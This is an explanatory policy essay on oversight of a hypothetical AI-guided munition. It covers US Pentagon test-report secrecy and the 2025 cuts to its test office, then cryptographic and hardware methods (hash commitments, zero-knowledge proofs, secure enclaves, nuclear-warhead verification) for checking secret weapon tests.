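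The Army may not manage to keep them secret, though. The munition lands and disarms when its time runs out, so an enemy patrol could pick one up. Only encryption or other tamper protection would then stop the enemy from copying the recogniser.

Error rates are the hardest case because the figures a legislator needs are also useful to an enemy. The overall success rate of 91% would be fairly safe to publish, but it does not show the nine attacks on civilian vehicles near villages. The Army could treat the two kinds of mistake differently. The share of tanks that the munition misses in each condition would help an enemy hide. The share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles is less useful to an enemy, although it might help in designing decoys. So the Army could announce that its tests support a rate of fewer than five civilian vehicles hit per 100 attacks in the approved conditions, and keep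 the list of conditions secret. A legislator would then have the figure that matters most for civilians' safety, but could not check whether soldiers stay within the approved conditions.

Training data can also expose intelligence sources. If some pictures of enemy tanks came from a satellite or a spy, releasing them could show what the satellite can photograph or where the spy was standing. A government could instead publish minimum counts, such as at least 500 pictures of each of twelve kinds of civilian vehicle. A full table of counts would be riskier, because if it listed no pictures taken in snow, an enemy could infer that the weapon may work poorly in snow and move then.

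Reports of failures become less sensitive once engineers have repaired the fault. While the munition still mistakes combine harvesters for armoured vehicles at dusk, an enemy could tow old harvesters into a field as decoys, and munitions would be wasted on them. After a successful repair, the decoys no longer work and the Army could publish the report.

Britain's defence ministry published a similar summary about the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. Readers could understand what had gone wrong without knowing the exact values of the Patriot computer's criteria. The summary also acknowledged a probable fault on the British side, the failure of the Tornado's own transponder.

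The test method is the best candidate for publication. If the Army disclosed that it had run only 40 simulated attacks near villages, any statistician could work out that 40 were too few to support a claim of a 1% error rate there. An enemy would gain almost nothing from the number. A list of the decoys that testers tried is more sensitive, because an enemy would know to try decoys that aren't on it.

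Legal opinions can also be summarised well, as the Dutch practice of publishing them suggests, provided the summary leaves out the list of conditions. But readers have to trust a summary's author unless testers can mathematically prove what it claims about the hidden data.

### Secrecy and bad news

US officials can restrict an unclassified document by marking it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which an agency shares only with people who have an official reason to see it. A test report can therefore come in three versions. A classified report on the munition might give its error rate near villages. A controlled report might state that the munition performed badly there, and a public one might mention only "limitations in some conditions".

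The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, must report to Congress by 31 January each year. If the report is classified or controlled, *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the office to submit an unrestricted version at the same time. Congress extended this rule to controlled reports in December 2022. The law previously required only an "unclassified version", and a controlled report is technically unclassified. The amendment looks like a response to disputes such as the one covered in Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon's Decision To Limit Details In Public Report*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had urged then defence secretary Lloyd Austin to restore detail to the public version.

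Two more disputes followed in July 2026. The first was over the annual report on the F-35 fighter by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The Pentagon ruled that the entire 2026 report was controlled information, so GAO could not release it, according to *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. A GAO official said this was the first such ruling in two decades of F-35 reports.

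On 30 July, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its public annual reports. In mid-August, POGO found that the files were still on the website for anyone who knew their addresses. By the end of the month, viewing the collection required a military access card, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). POGO argues that the removal breaks the law because a separate statute requires the Pentagon to post its mandatory reports to Congress on a public website.

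The Pentagon called the removal "a proactive measure designed to strengthen U.S. operational security posture". An official also told Federal News Network that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from the reports. This argument has some merit, because software can combine hundreds of harmless facts to reveal what no single page does. GAO has also warned that malicious actors can exploit public data about defence personnel and operations.

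The argument for secrecy is much weaker for old reports than for future ones. Any serious adversary has presumably kept copies of documents that were online for years, and POGO has reposted the ones it found. The people most likely to be inconvenienced are citizens, journalists and congressional staff.

The reports also contained plenty of bad news that an enemy could hardly use. For example, the fault in the Small Diameter Bomb II seemed to come back after the Air Force had fixed it. This is embarrassing for the Air Force and the manufacturer, but knowing about it would not help an enemy defend a tank.

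Outsiders can't establish whether officials wanted to avoid embarrassment. But in both disputes the Pentagon restricted a kind of report that it had treated as safe to publish for about two decades or more, and much of what it withheld was about weapons that work badly. Legislators therefore have good reason to ask what specific harm each restriction prevents. When results were secret from the start, outsiders don't have even this earlier practice for comparison.

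### What each overseer can demand, block and publish

The table shows roughly what each body could do about the munition.

| Who | Can demand | Can block | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Whatever its contract provides | Access to its own data, if the contract leaves them out | Advertising, but no secret results |
| Army testers | Test data from the developers, and munitions to fly | Nothing directly, though they can report a failure | Very little |
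| DOT&E | Any Pentagon record its director considers necessary; places for observers at tests | Operational testing of a major programme, by rejecting the plan | An annual report |
| Pentagon inspector general | Records, and replies to its recommendations | Nothing | Audits, without the sensitive details |
| GAO | Records within a "reasonable time" | Nothing | Reports, minus anything the Pentagon restricts |
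| Congressional committees | Information on operational tests; reviews by GAO | Money, and whole programmes by passing a law | Letters, hearings and reports, without the secret parts |

On paper, DOT&E has the strongest position inside the Pentagon. Its observers can attend operational tests and the preparation for them. It has a right to see simulation data promptly, including the evidence that engineers used to check the simulator. Its director can take a concern to the defence secretary without anyone else's approval. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. If the munition belonged to a major programme, DOT&E could refuse to approve a test plan with only 40 attacks near villages.

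It could not reject the munition itself. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* does not let a major programme move beyond low-rate production, the first small batches, until initial operational testing is complete. The Army must therefore finish the tests, but officials can still buy a weapon that did badly in them. According to a summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, other parts of the same law bar contractors' employees who worked on a system from running its operational tests, and simulation alone does not count as operational testing.

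These powers do not fully cover machine learning weapons. DOT&E can only advise on developmental testing, which is when engineers usually test the recogniser on stored images and compare retrained versions. The strictest rules also apply only to major programmes, and a cheap munition may not be one.

GAO works for Congress, and the Pentagon must give it records within a reasonable time. If the Pentagon doesn't, GAO's head can write to the defence secretary, who then has 20 days to respond. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examined how well this worked. GAO had carried out 741 reviews involving the department in just under three years, and it cited significant delays in only five. The audit looked closely at three of the five, including one about the department's policies on the law of war. In all three, GAO had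 asked for classified documents or plans for future operations, and it had waited between 10 and 23 months for them. It never used its 20-day procedure in these reviews, preferring to keep negotiating.

GAO has good access to records in most audits, but its access is worst where the records are most sensitive. A long wait for records would be especially damaging in an audit of a learned weapon. If the Army retrained the munition's recogniser every month, GAO might receive test results for a version 10 to 23 updates old.

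The inspector general recommended a clearer process for sensitive requests. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, who takes part in both senior reviews of autonomous weapons, did not reply to the draft, and the auditors could only ask again. GAO has the same difficulty on a larger scale, with 1,567 recommendations to the Pentagon open in July 2026, 53 of them marked as priorities, according to Legis1.

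Congressional committees have more leverage. They receive notices of waivers and can ask DOT&E's director for any information about operational testing, which the director must by law provide. Individual members have less power. In August 2026 Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, a New Jersey Democrat, sent the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 26 questions about DOT&E and requested answers within two weeks (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They asked what analysis had informed the removal of the public reports and whether arms companies had helped choose which programmes would escape oversight. Both belong to the minority party, so they cannot issue a committee's request by themselves.

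Committees also depend on the quality of the reports they receive. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) quotes the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, on having AI draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. A language model could summarise the munition's tests well but omit the detail about buses, and an official who spends five hours on the report is less likely to notice. Members can partly protect themselves by asking for the table of results as well as the text.

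### The test office after the 2025 cuts

Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut DOT&E's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to GAO. The land warfare group, which would probably handle the munition, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its oversight. But there are now about 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 2.1. This is a rough measure because it includes administrative posts and excludes military staff. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both.

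They also had trouble reaching the evidence. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation, manages the office's raw test data under contract. Its president told employees that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for DOT&E, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. DOT&E's staff then lost normal access to the data for about two months. The office also lost some of its secure workspace. Officials can't open Secret test reports at an ordinary desk, so a legal right to every record is less useful without that space.

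GAO's interviewees feared that soldiers would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortfalls. Missing test data is a separate problem from secrecy, because declassifying the file would not help outsiders if nobody had measured a munition's errors near villages. A legislator who hears only that the results are secret cannot tell whether the file is thorough.

Hegseth argued that the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He later said of the wider policy, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This is a serious argument, since soldiers can also die while they wait for a weapon that testers are still examining. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points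 out that GAO identified a risk but no case in which a faulty weapon had reached troops undetected.

But the Pentagon has done little to show that the trade is a good one. Congress asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due 60 days after a spending law took effect. DOT&E had not submitted it by May 2026. The public version of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) is dated March, although the legal deadline for the report is the end of January.

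The munition might never appear on DOT&E's list, because the Army could buy it through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for building prototypes and fielding new weapons. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such projects, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more. DOT&E staff worry that the services could choose this route to avoid some testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these projects and of classified programmes.

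### Late testers and unfinished safeguards

GAO had also found, in December 2025, that Pentagon policy often brought testers in too late. It compared the policies with the practices of successful companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated rounds, ask users for feedback throughout, and rely on digital twins (detailed computer models of the product). The policies for the most expensive kinds of weapons programme mostly lacked these practices.

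A tester involved when the Army was planning to buy the munition could have asked for records of the manufacturer's individual simulated attacks, the right to run its simulator, and pictures of buses. Once the Army has signed the contract, it has to negotiate for each of these.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy was behind the rejection. It did not want to require written arrangements for user feedback, and planned instead to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their testing groups. In most of the other replies, the Pentagon promised new policies, with dates between the end of 2026 and January 2028. All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026.

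This response is friendlier than the one to complaints about DOT&E, perhaps because early testing can speed up a programme while independent oversight can slow it down. In November 2025 Hegseth also ordered the department to reduce test oversight and streamline its requirements. GAO had already sent its draft to the Pentagon and did not assess the change.

The safeguards specific to AI are also incomplete. In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 "Responsible AI" tasks to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reviewed the results. By April, 29 of the tasks were unfinished, and in February the division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). A council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August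 2025. Officials said other work had come first, including guidance on generative AI.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the projects included weapons for target recognition or for seeing through camouflage. For four of the ten, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that for three of the ten, respondents weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs.

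The first finding is less serious than it sounds, because a target recogniser can have strict accuracy requirements that nobody labelled as Responsible AI. The uncertainty about monitoring is more worrying, because a machine learning weapon can get worse when its surroundings change, even if its software stays the same. Ten answers can't represent the 378 AI uses that the department had reported by February, but they show that the people closest to a project may not know what checks will follow.

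### What an AI company knows, and what it can't see

The munition's manufacturer trained its own recogniser, so it knows which pictures it used. When the Pentagon licenses a general model, for example to run a headquarters agent that proposes search areas for the munition, the company that built the model knows how it trained it and where its own tests found weaknesses. But the company will usually not see what soldiers type into the model on a classified network, or the model's replies.

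Each side therefore holds information that the other needs. For example, the company might discover that the newest version of its model confuses similar village names in long documents. The company would not know that a headquarters uses the model to choose search areas, and the headquarters would learn of the fault only if the company reported it. If the agent sent munitions to the wrong village, the company might never hear about it, because the incident report would be Secret.

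In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute was about who decides how the military may use a model. Under the Pentagon's January strategy, as GAO summarises it, Responsible AI means using models without usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications".

The Pentagon's position would appeal to commanders, who would not want a supplier's terms to rule out a lawful operation during a war. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide which weapons a country uses. But the supplier may know better than anyone where its model is unreliable, and a limit in the contract is one way to act on that knowledge before an accident.

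Such a limit would be hard to enforce anyway. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model on a secret network has to rely on the military's word, as legislators do. A more practical contract might give a few of the company's employees security clearances, require the Pentagon to show them serious failures, and require the company to disclose known weaknesses in each new version. The cleared employees could then warn the headquarters about the village names, but they could not tell the public whether it had heeded the warning.

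## Proving a claim about hidden tests with cryptography and hardware

An outsider who cannot read a secret test report may still be able to check parts of it. Suppose an allied government is asked to let the US Army use the fictional munition from its territory, and sends an engineer without a US security clearance to check the statement that the munition passed its tests. That statement combines five claims:

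1. The Army ran these tests, and nobody has altered the records since.
2. It ran them on this version of the recogniser.
3. The results were as stated.
4. The test scenes suited the places where soldiers will use the munition.
5. The munitions in service run the same version.

Cryptography can help a great deal with the first three claims, and tamper-resistant hardware can help with the fifth. The fourth is a judgement about the world, so mathematics can support it only indirectly.

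### Sealing a record with a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. Changing one pixel of one picture produces a completely different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can find two files that have the same hash. If the Army gives the engineer the hash of the recogniser's file on 1 March, it cannot present a different file in June as the original. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because it fixes the file without revealing it.

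An enemy could work out the contents of a short or predictable file from its hash. If the file held only the error rate near villages, the enemy could hash every rate from 0% to 100% and see which one matched. The Army therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keeps that number secret until it opens the commitment.

One hash can also cover many records. To build this structure, called a Merkle tree, the Army hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. With 10,000 records, the Army can later reveal one of them along with 14 intermediate hashes, and the engineer can confirm that the record belongs to the sealed set without seeing the other 9,999.

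A hash shows only that a record has not changed since the Army sealed it. If a tester labelled a bus as a tank before then, the hash will still match.

### Opening records at random

After the Army has sealed all the records, the engineer picks a random sample to check for false ones. As with clean trials, if 1% of the records are false, 300 random picks will include none of them about 5% of the time. The engineer must also be able to recognise a false record, for instance by comparing its label with the original film or by running the sealed recogniser on the frames again.

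When a set is small, the engineer needs to open a larger share of its records. Suppose the Army had recorded the munition's nine attacks on buses and lorries near villages as attacks on armoured vehicles. An engineer who opened 40 of the 140 records would miss all nine about 4% of the time. If only one record were false, the engineer would miss it 71% of the time. For live trials, the engineer should probably ask to open nearly all the records.

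Every opening reveals a scene, which an ally might be allowed to see but a rival state probably would not.

The same idea works for the calculation inside a model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the party running the model commits to all the intermediate values of a run, then opens the values along a path through the network. For a language model with seven billion parameters (internal numbers), committing took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof with an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds. But the openings include some of the model's parameters, so many checks on the munition's recogniser would gradually expose the file that the Army most needs to protect.

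### Proving a score without showing the test

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, it could show that the sealed recogniser, run on the sealed scenes, mistook fewer than 20 of 2,000 civilian vehicles for armoured ones. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of this type for language models, which shows an auditor that a committed model gets a stated score on a set of texts without revealing the model's weights. Those texts are public, so the Army would need a variant that also hides the scenes.

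The proof relies on the fact that a neural network mostly multiplies and adds. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual procedure. The two sides first translate the model into equations, so the engineer learns its layout but not its weights. The Army then runs the model and commits to the values that the equations need. The proof works backwards from the output, reducing a claim about each layer to a claim about the layer before it, until it reaches the committed inputs.

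Many systems make each reduction with a method called sumcheck, which lets someone check a huge sum without adding it up. A small example shows how it works. Take the formula

h(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy

and suppose that the Army claims its four values, with x and y each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

1. The Army adds up over y only and sends the result, g(x) = 2 + 7x. The engineer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
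2. The engineer picks a random x, say 5. The claim is now that h(5, 0) + h(5, 1) = g(5) = 37.
3. The Army sends h(5, y) = 11 + 15y. The engineer checks that 11 + 26 = 37, and picks a random y, say 4.
4. The engineer works out h(5, 4) directly. It is 71, which matches 11 + 15 × 4.

If the Army had claimed a total of 12, it would have had to send a false line in the first step, such as 2 + 8x. Two different lines agree at one point at most, so a random x almost certainly exposes the lie or forces the Army to send another false claim, which the last step catches. Real systems choose x from a much larger range, about 2¹²⁴ numbers in one recent case. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. In a real proof, the engineer cannot compute the last value alone because it depends on the secret weights, so the Army opens that value from its commitment. Random masking keeps the opened values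 from revealing anything about the weights.

Software can derive the "random" choices from a hash of everything sent so far, so the engineer doesn't have to be present and the proof becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### What proofs cost in 2026

Proofs take far longer than the calculations they cover. Sanjaya and colleagues measured an existing system, zkGPT, on the small language model GPT-2. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a run that took 94.55 milliseconds, about 1,560 times longer. Their own method splits the proof into parts that run in parallel and cut the proving time by a factor of up to 6.84.

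Two systems from late 2026 handle much larger models. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved runs of a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor in 41 to 50 times the ordinary running time. Anthropic announced the other system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts its overhead at about 72 times on average and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), in a review of the field, gives the proving time for the nearest match to the munition's recogniser, a much smaller model that classifies images.

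| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkCNN | Image classifier, 15 million parameters | 88.3 seconds per prediction | Yes |
| zkLLM | Language model, 7 billion | 388 seconds per run | Yes |
| Sable | Language model, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens (word pieces) | No |
| FlashProve | Language model, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active per token | About 110 tokens a second | Yes |

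At 88.3 seconds per picture, proofs for 10,000 test pictures would take about ten days on one machine, and larger pictures would take longer. Such delays are a serious problem for a chatbot, but the Army needs to prove a test only once for each version of the recogniser, so it could tolerate a few weeks of computing. The munition could not produce such a proof in flight.

Frequent retraining also matters less if nobody has to design each proof by hand. In *ZKTorch*, Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) built a compiler that automatically translates models into provable pieces. Proving was up to six times faster than in an earlier general-purpose system.

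Proof systems also require exact whole-number arithmetic, while most models use rounded decimals whose last digits can vary between machines. Solberg's whole-number version of one model picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The Army would therefore have to install the whole-number version of the recogniser in the munition, because otherwise the proof would be about the score of a slightly different model.

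### Running the test in a sealed computer

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip whose contents are hidden even from the computer's owner. The chip can sign a certificate that identifies the code running inside the enclave, a process called remote attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how an auditor compares the certificate with published fingerprints of the source code.

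The Army and the ally could use an enclave to run a test that neither sees in full:

1. They agree on a short scoring program, and each keeps its fingerprint.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a certificate containing the fingerprint.
3. Each side checks the certificate. The Army then sends its recogniser in encrypted form, and the ally sends its own test scenes.
4. The enclave runs the recogniser on the scenes and releases only the agreed figures.
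5. It erases the recogniser and the scenes.

An enclave can run the recogniser unmodified, usually at close to ordinary speed. But the engineer has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's physical defences, whereas a zero-knowledge proof needs no trusted chip.

The table matches the tools to the five claims.

| Claim | Tools that help | What the engineer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| The records are genuine and unaltered | Hash commitments, random openings | That unopened records were true when sealed |
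| The tests used this model | Zero-knowledge proof or enclave | That the sealed model is the one meant for service |
| The results were as stated | Zero-knowledge proof or enclave | The labels and, with an enclave, the chip |
| The scenes were suitable | Only indirect help, from random openings and the ally's own scenes | Judgements about future battlefields and the enemy |
| Munitions in service run the same model | Certificates from a chip in the munition, random checks of the stock | The chip, and that nobody changes the software afterwards |

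Proofs and enclaves cover calculations on stored data. Neither can establish what stood on the range when the munition dived.

### The method for nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when they need to confirm that an object offered for dismantling is a real warhead without learning how it is built. Earlier proposals relied on an "information barrier", an electronic box that measures the object's secret properties and shows only a green or red light. The inspector has to worry that the host tampered with the box, while the host has to worry that the box leaks secret information.

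In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper, the physicists Alex Glaser and Rob Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all. They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair. Bob inspects nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals match, the bags held equal numbers, but the totals don't reveal how many marbles came from the bags. If the bags differ, Alice needs a rigged pair to hide the difference, and there is only a one in ten chance that Bob leaves that pair uninspected.

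They published the warhead method in Nature in 2014, as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. It uses neutrons in place of marbles and works roughly like this:

1. The two sides agree on a total count for each detector, say 1,200. This is what a detector would record with nothing in the neutron beam.
2. The host privately measures how many neutrons pass through a genuine warhead at each position. If 700 would reach a certain detector, the host preloads that detector with 500.
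3. The inspector decides at random which preloaded set to use with the reference warhead and which with the object under inspection.
4. Both objects go into the beam. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector ends up near 1,200, so the inspector sees a flat image and learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed plutonium and 800 neutrons get through, the detector shows 1,300.

The random choice stops the host from preparing a special preload for a fake. Glaser (2015), in slides for a talk at Los Alamos, put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. A host who cheats also risks exposing secrets, because a mismatched preload leaves a pattern on the detectors.

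The first experiment, reported two years after the Nature paper in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016), used two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium to represent a warhead. Its seven detectors contained a liquid in which neutrons create visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to hack. When the inspected object matched the reference, the counts scattered randomly around the agreed total. The system clearly detected three fakes: one with its cubes swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A fourth, with one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline. Random noise would produce a difference that large about 1.3% of the time, and the researchers recommended a stricter criterion or repeated tests.

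Fast-neutron measurements also don't distinguish plutonium isotopes well, so a host might substitute cheaper reactor material. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, Engel and Danagoulian (2019) used slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host disguises the readings by placing a filter of unknown composition in the beam. Using molybdenum and tungsten to represent two plutonium isotopes, they detected objects with the wrong mixture after measuring each for about five minutes. A box built to look identical from the front passed at that angle but failed when they turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. They had no plutonium to test, and inspectors would need the warhead's core removed first.

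The inspector also has to know that nobody has swapped the detectors. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes a detector with an optical structure too complex to copy. Before handing it over, the inspector shines a laser into it from various positions and angles and records the responses. The inspector can later repeat some of these measurements to check whether it is the same detector. The host can take some detectors apart to look for hidden devices.

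The warhead method shows only that an object matches a reference, so someone must first establish that the reference is genuine. Engel and Danagoulian suggest taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile during an unannounced visit to a base. For the munition, the reference would be the version that passed the tests. The method corresponds to the fifth claim and would not show whether the recogniser works well.

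In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory doubt that nuclear verification carries over to AI. They cite the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked alike from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told the missiles apart by their neutron signatures. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. This is a strong objection to any claim that a test proves a weapon safe, but a weaker one to a claim that two weapons run the same software, since comparing two files is easier than comparing two warheads. It is still difficult to know which file a munition is really running, and the Army can replace that file in seconds after the inspector leaves.

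### Sealed records of attacks

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, proposed using sealed records to check individual attacks afterwards. They wanted a treaty that would let people fire weapons by remote control but forbid weapons to choose targets themselves, with narrow exceptions for defence against incoming projectiles. They proposed checking attacks because they considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous mode, and expected states to reject such an inspection as too intrusive.

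1. The operator and the commander each carry a physical key with an identity code, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The control console records what the operator saw, the commands, and video of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a "glass box" on the console hashes the last part of this record and adds the time. The box has published hardware and software, hence its name. The hash and time together form a "use of force identifier".
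4. The console sends the identifier to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired.
5. The state keeps the full records. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the identifiers, which would be meaningless to anyone who stole them.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for its record. The state can reveal selected parts, and the hash shows whether anyone has altered them. The order must also have come before the shot.

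The scheme would suit the tap version of the munition. A record would show the picture, the box and how long the soldier looked before tapping. Gubrud and Altmann would also ask whether the picture alone was good enough to identify the target, because they did not want commanders to rely on machine recognition. The area version would fail because no person orders each individual attack.

They called the scheme a "conceptual sketch", and it has gaps. A hash cannot show that the person at the console was thinking about the target, and a state could leave the glass boxes off some weapons.

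In a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argued that sealed records combined with inspections and national intelligence would deter cheating. Part of their case was that a powerful autonomous weapon needs large-scale trials, which are hard to hide. This point is more convincing for a swarm of aircraft than for a small munition, because an army can do much of the munition's testing indoors, on stored images and in simulation.

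### A protocol for the munition

The Army and the ally could combine these tools as follows:

1. Seal the model. The Army gives the engineer a hash of the recogniser and the attack code, including the threshold of 0.85.
2. Seal the scenes. The Army commits to 10,000 labelled scenes and states how many show villages, buses, snow and so on. The two sides agree which scores to calculate and what counts as a pass.
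3. Prove the score. The Army supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed recogniser met the agreed standard on the sealed scenes.
4. Add outside scenes. The engineer brings 1,000 scenes filmed in the ally's own countryside, and an enclave runs the recogniser on them.
5. Open a sample. The engineer picks 300 of the Army's scenes at random and views them in a room that the Army controls.
6. Seal the live trials. Glass boxes on the range hash the footage and results of each simulated attack as it happens.
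7. Check the stock. The engineer picks serial numbers at random and sends each of those munitions a fresh random number. A chip in the munition signs that number together with the hash of its software, so the Army cannot replay an old answer.

After each retraining, the Army would seal the new model, prove its score again and update the stock. The live trials would take the longest, and the two sides would have to agree on how many to repeat.

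### Attacks on the protocol

The Army could choose easy scenes. If its village pictures all show empty lanes at noon, the zero-knowledge proof will be valid but nearly worthless. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes proofs about how well a model generalises, assumes that the dataset is authentic and does not address a provider who chooses or forges it. The munition's protocol partly addresses this problem by having the engineer see 300 of the scenes and supply 1,000 more. This should expose a badly skewed collection, but it cannot cover a decoy that the enemy has not yet invented.

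A related trick is to rehearse in secret. Suppose a poor recogniser has a 20% chance of passing by luck on a given set of scenes. If the Army tries ten sets and seals only the best, its chance of a pass rises to 89%. Using the ally's scenes guards against this, provided that the Army seals the recogniser before the engineer hands over the scenes.

Swapping the model after the checks is harder to prevent. A chip that starts only approved software would help, as would repeated random checks of 300 munitions, which would usually catch a swap in 1% of the stock. But the Army owns the munitions and could change them all the day after an inspection. It would also have a good reason to refuse to lock the software permanently, since US policy requires that engineers be able to reprogram such weapons quickly. Sealed flight records that include the software's hash might reveal a swap afterwards, if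 the munition could send them before impact.

Compromised hardware is a serious threat to the enclave and to the chip in the munition. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes a paper in which the chip maker NVIDIA excludes "Sophisticated Physical attacks" from the protection its enclaves offer. An army with the machine in its own laboratory is that kind of attacker. Enclave-based services have also had trouble in ordinary use. In November 2026, the AI reseller OpenRouter disconnected three providers after researchers planted fake secrets in prompts and found that someone had used them. Miller reports that one of the providers apparently relies entirely on enclaves. The chips may not have failed, because data can leak elsewhere in such a service.

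Following the warhead researchers' approach to detectors, the ally could bring five identical computers, let the Army take four apart, and run the test on the fifth. The Army would then keep the fifth so that no secrets left the building. Zero-knowledge proofs do not need a trusted chip, but their software can contain mistakes. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve exists as a paper, a protocol in the proof-checking language Lean, and running code, and that its developers do not promise that the three match.

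Repeated questions can leak secrets even if every proof is perfect, because each answer reveals some information. An engineer who learns the score for all 140 attacks and then for the 100 in open country can work out the score near villages by subtraction. Answering only "pass" or "fail" does not solve this, since seven such answers with different pass marks can identify a whole number between 0 and 127. The greatest risk comes from letting the ally submit its own scenes. If the engineer submitted 1,000 pictures of disguised tanks, the score would show how well the disguises worked. The two sides can reduce these leaks by fixing the questions in advance, reporting only a few pooled figures and limiting the number of runs. However, an engineer who notices something odd may then have no questions left to investigate it.

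Sable was built for public models, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of its proofs would leak the weights of a secret model. FlashProve hides the weights. Each commitment supports at most 688,127 batches of proofs, but the munition's tests would need far fewer.

### No known military trial

No military appears to have publicly reported using a scheme like this for a learned weapon. The warhead experiments described above used ordinary metals, and the largest proofs cover commercial language models. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers attended a workshop on the wider problem of producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them (summarised in *AViD Workshop 2026*). In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) surveyed methods for checking compliance with a possible treaty on AI training and concluded on 1 December that the technical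 tools are not ready to deploy.

Agreements about weapons are also particularly difficult. Oxford AIGI's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds workable ways to verify some international AI agreements, but warns that detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons face "severe political challenges". An ally that already shares secrets with the United States might accept the munition's protocol long before a rival state would.

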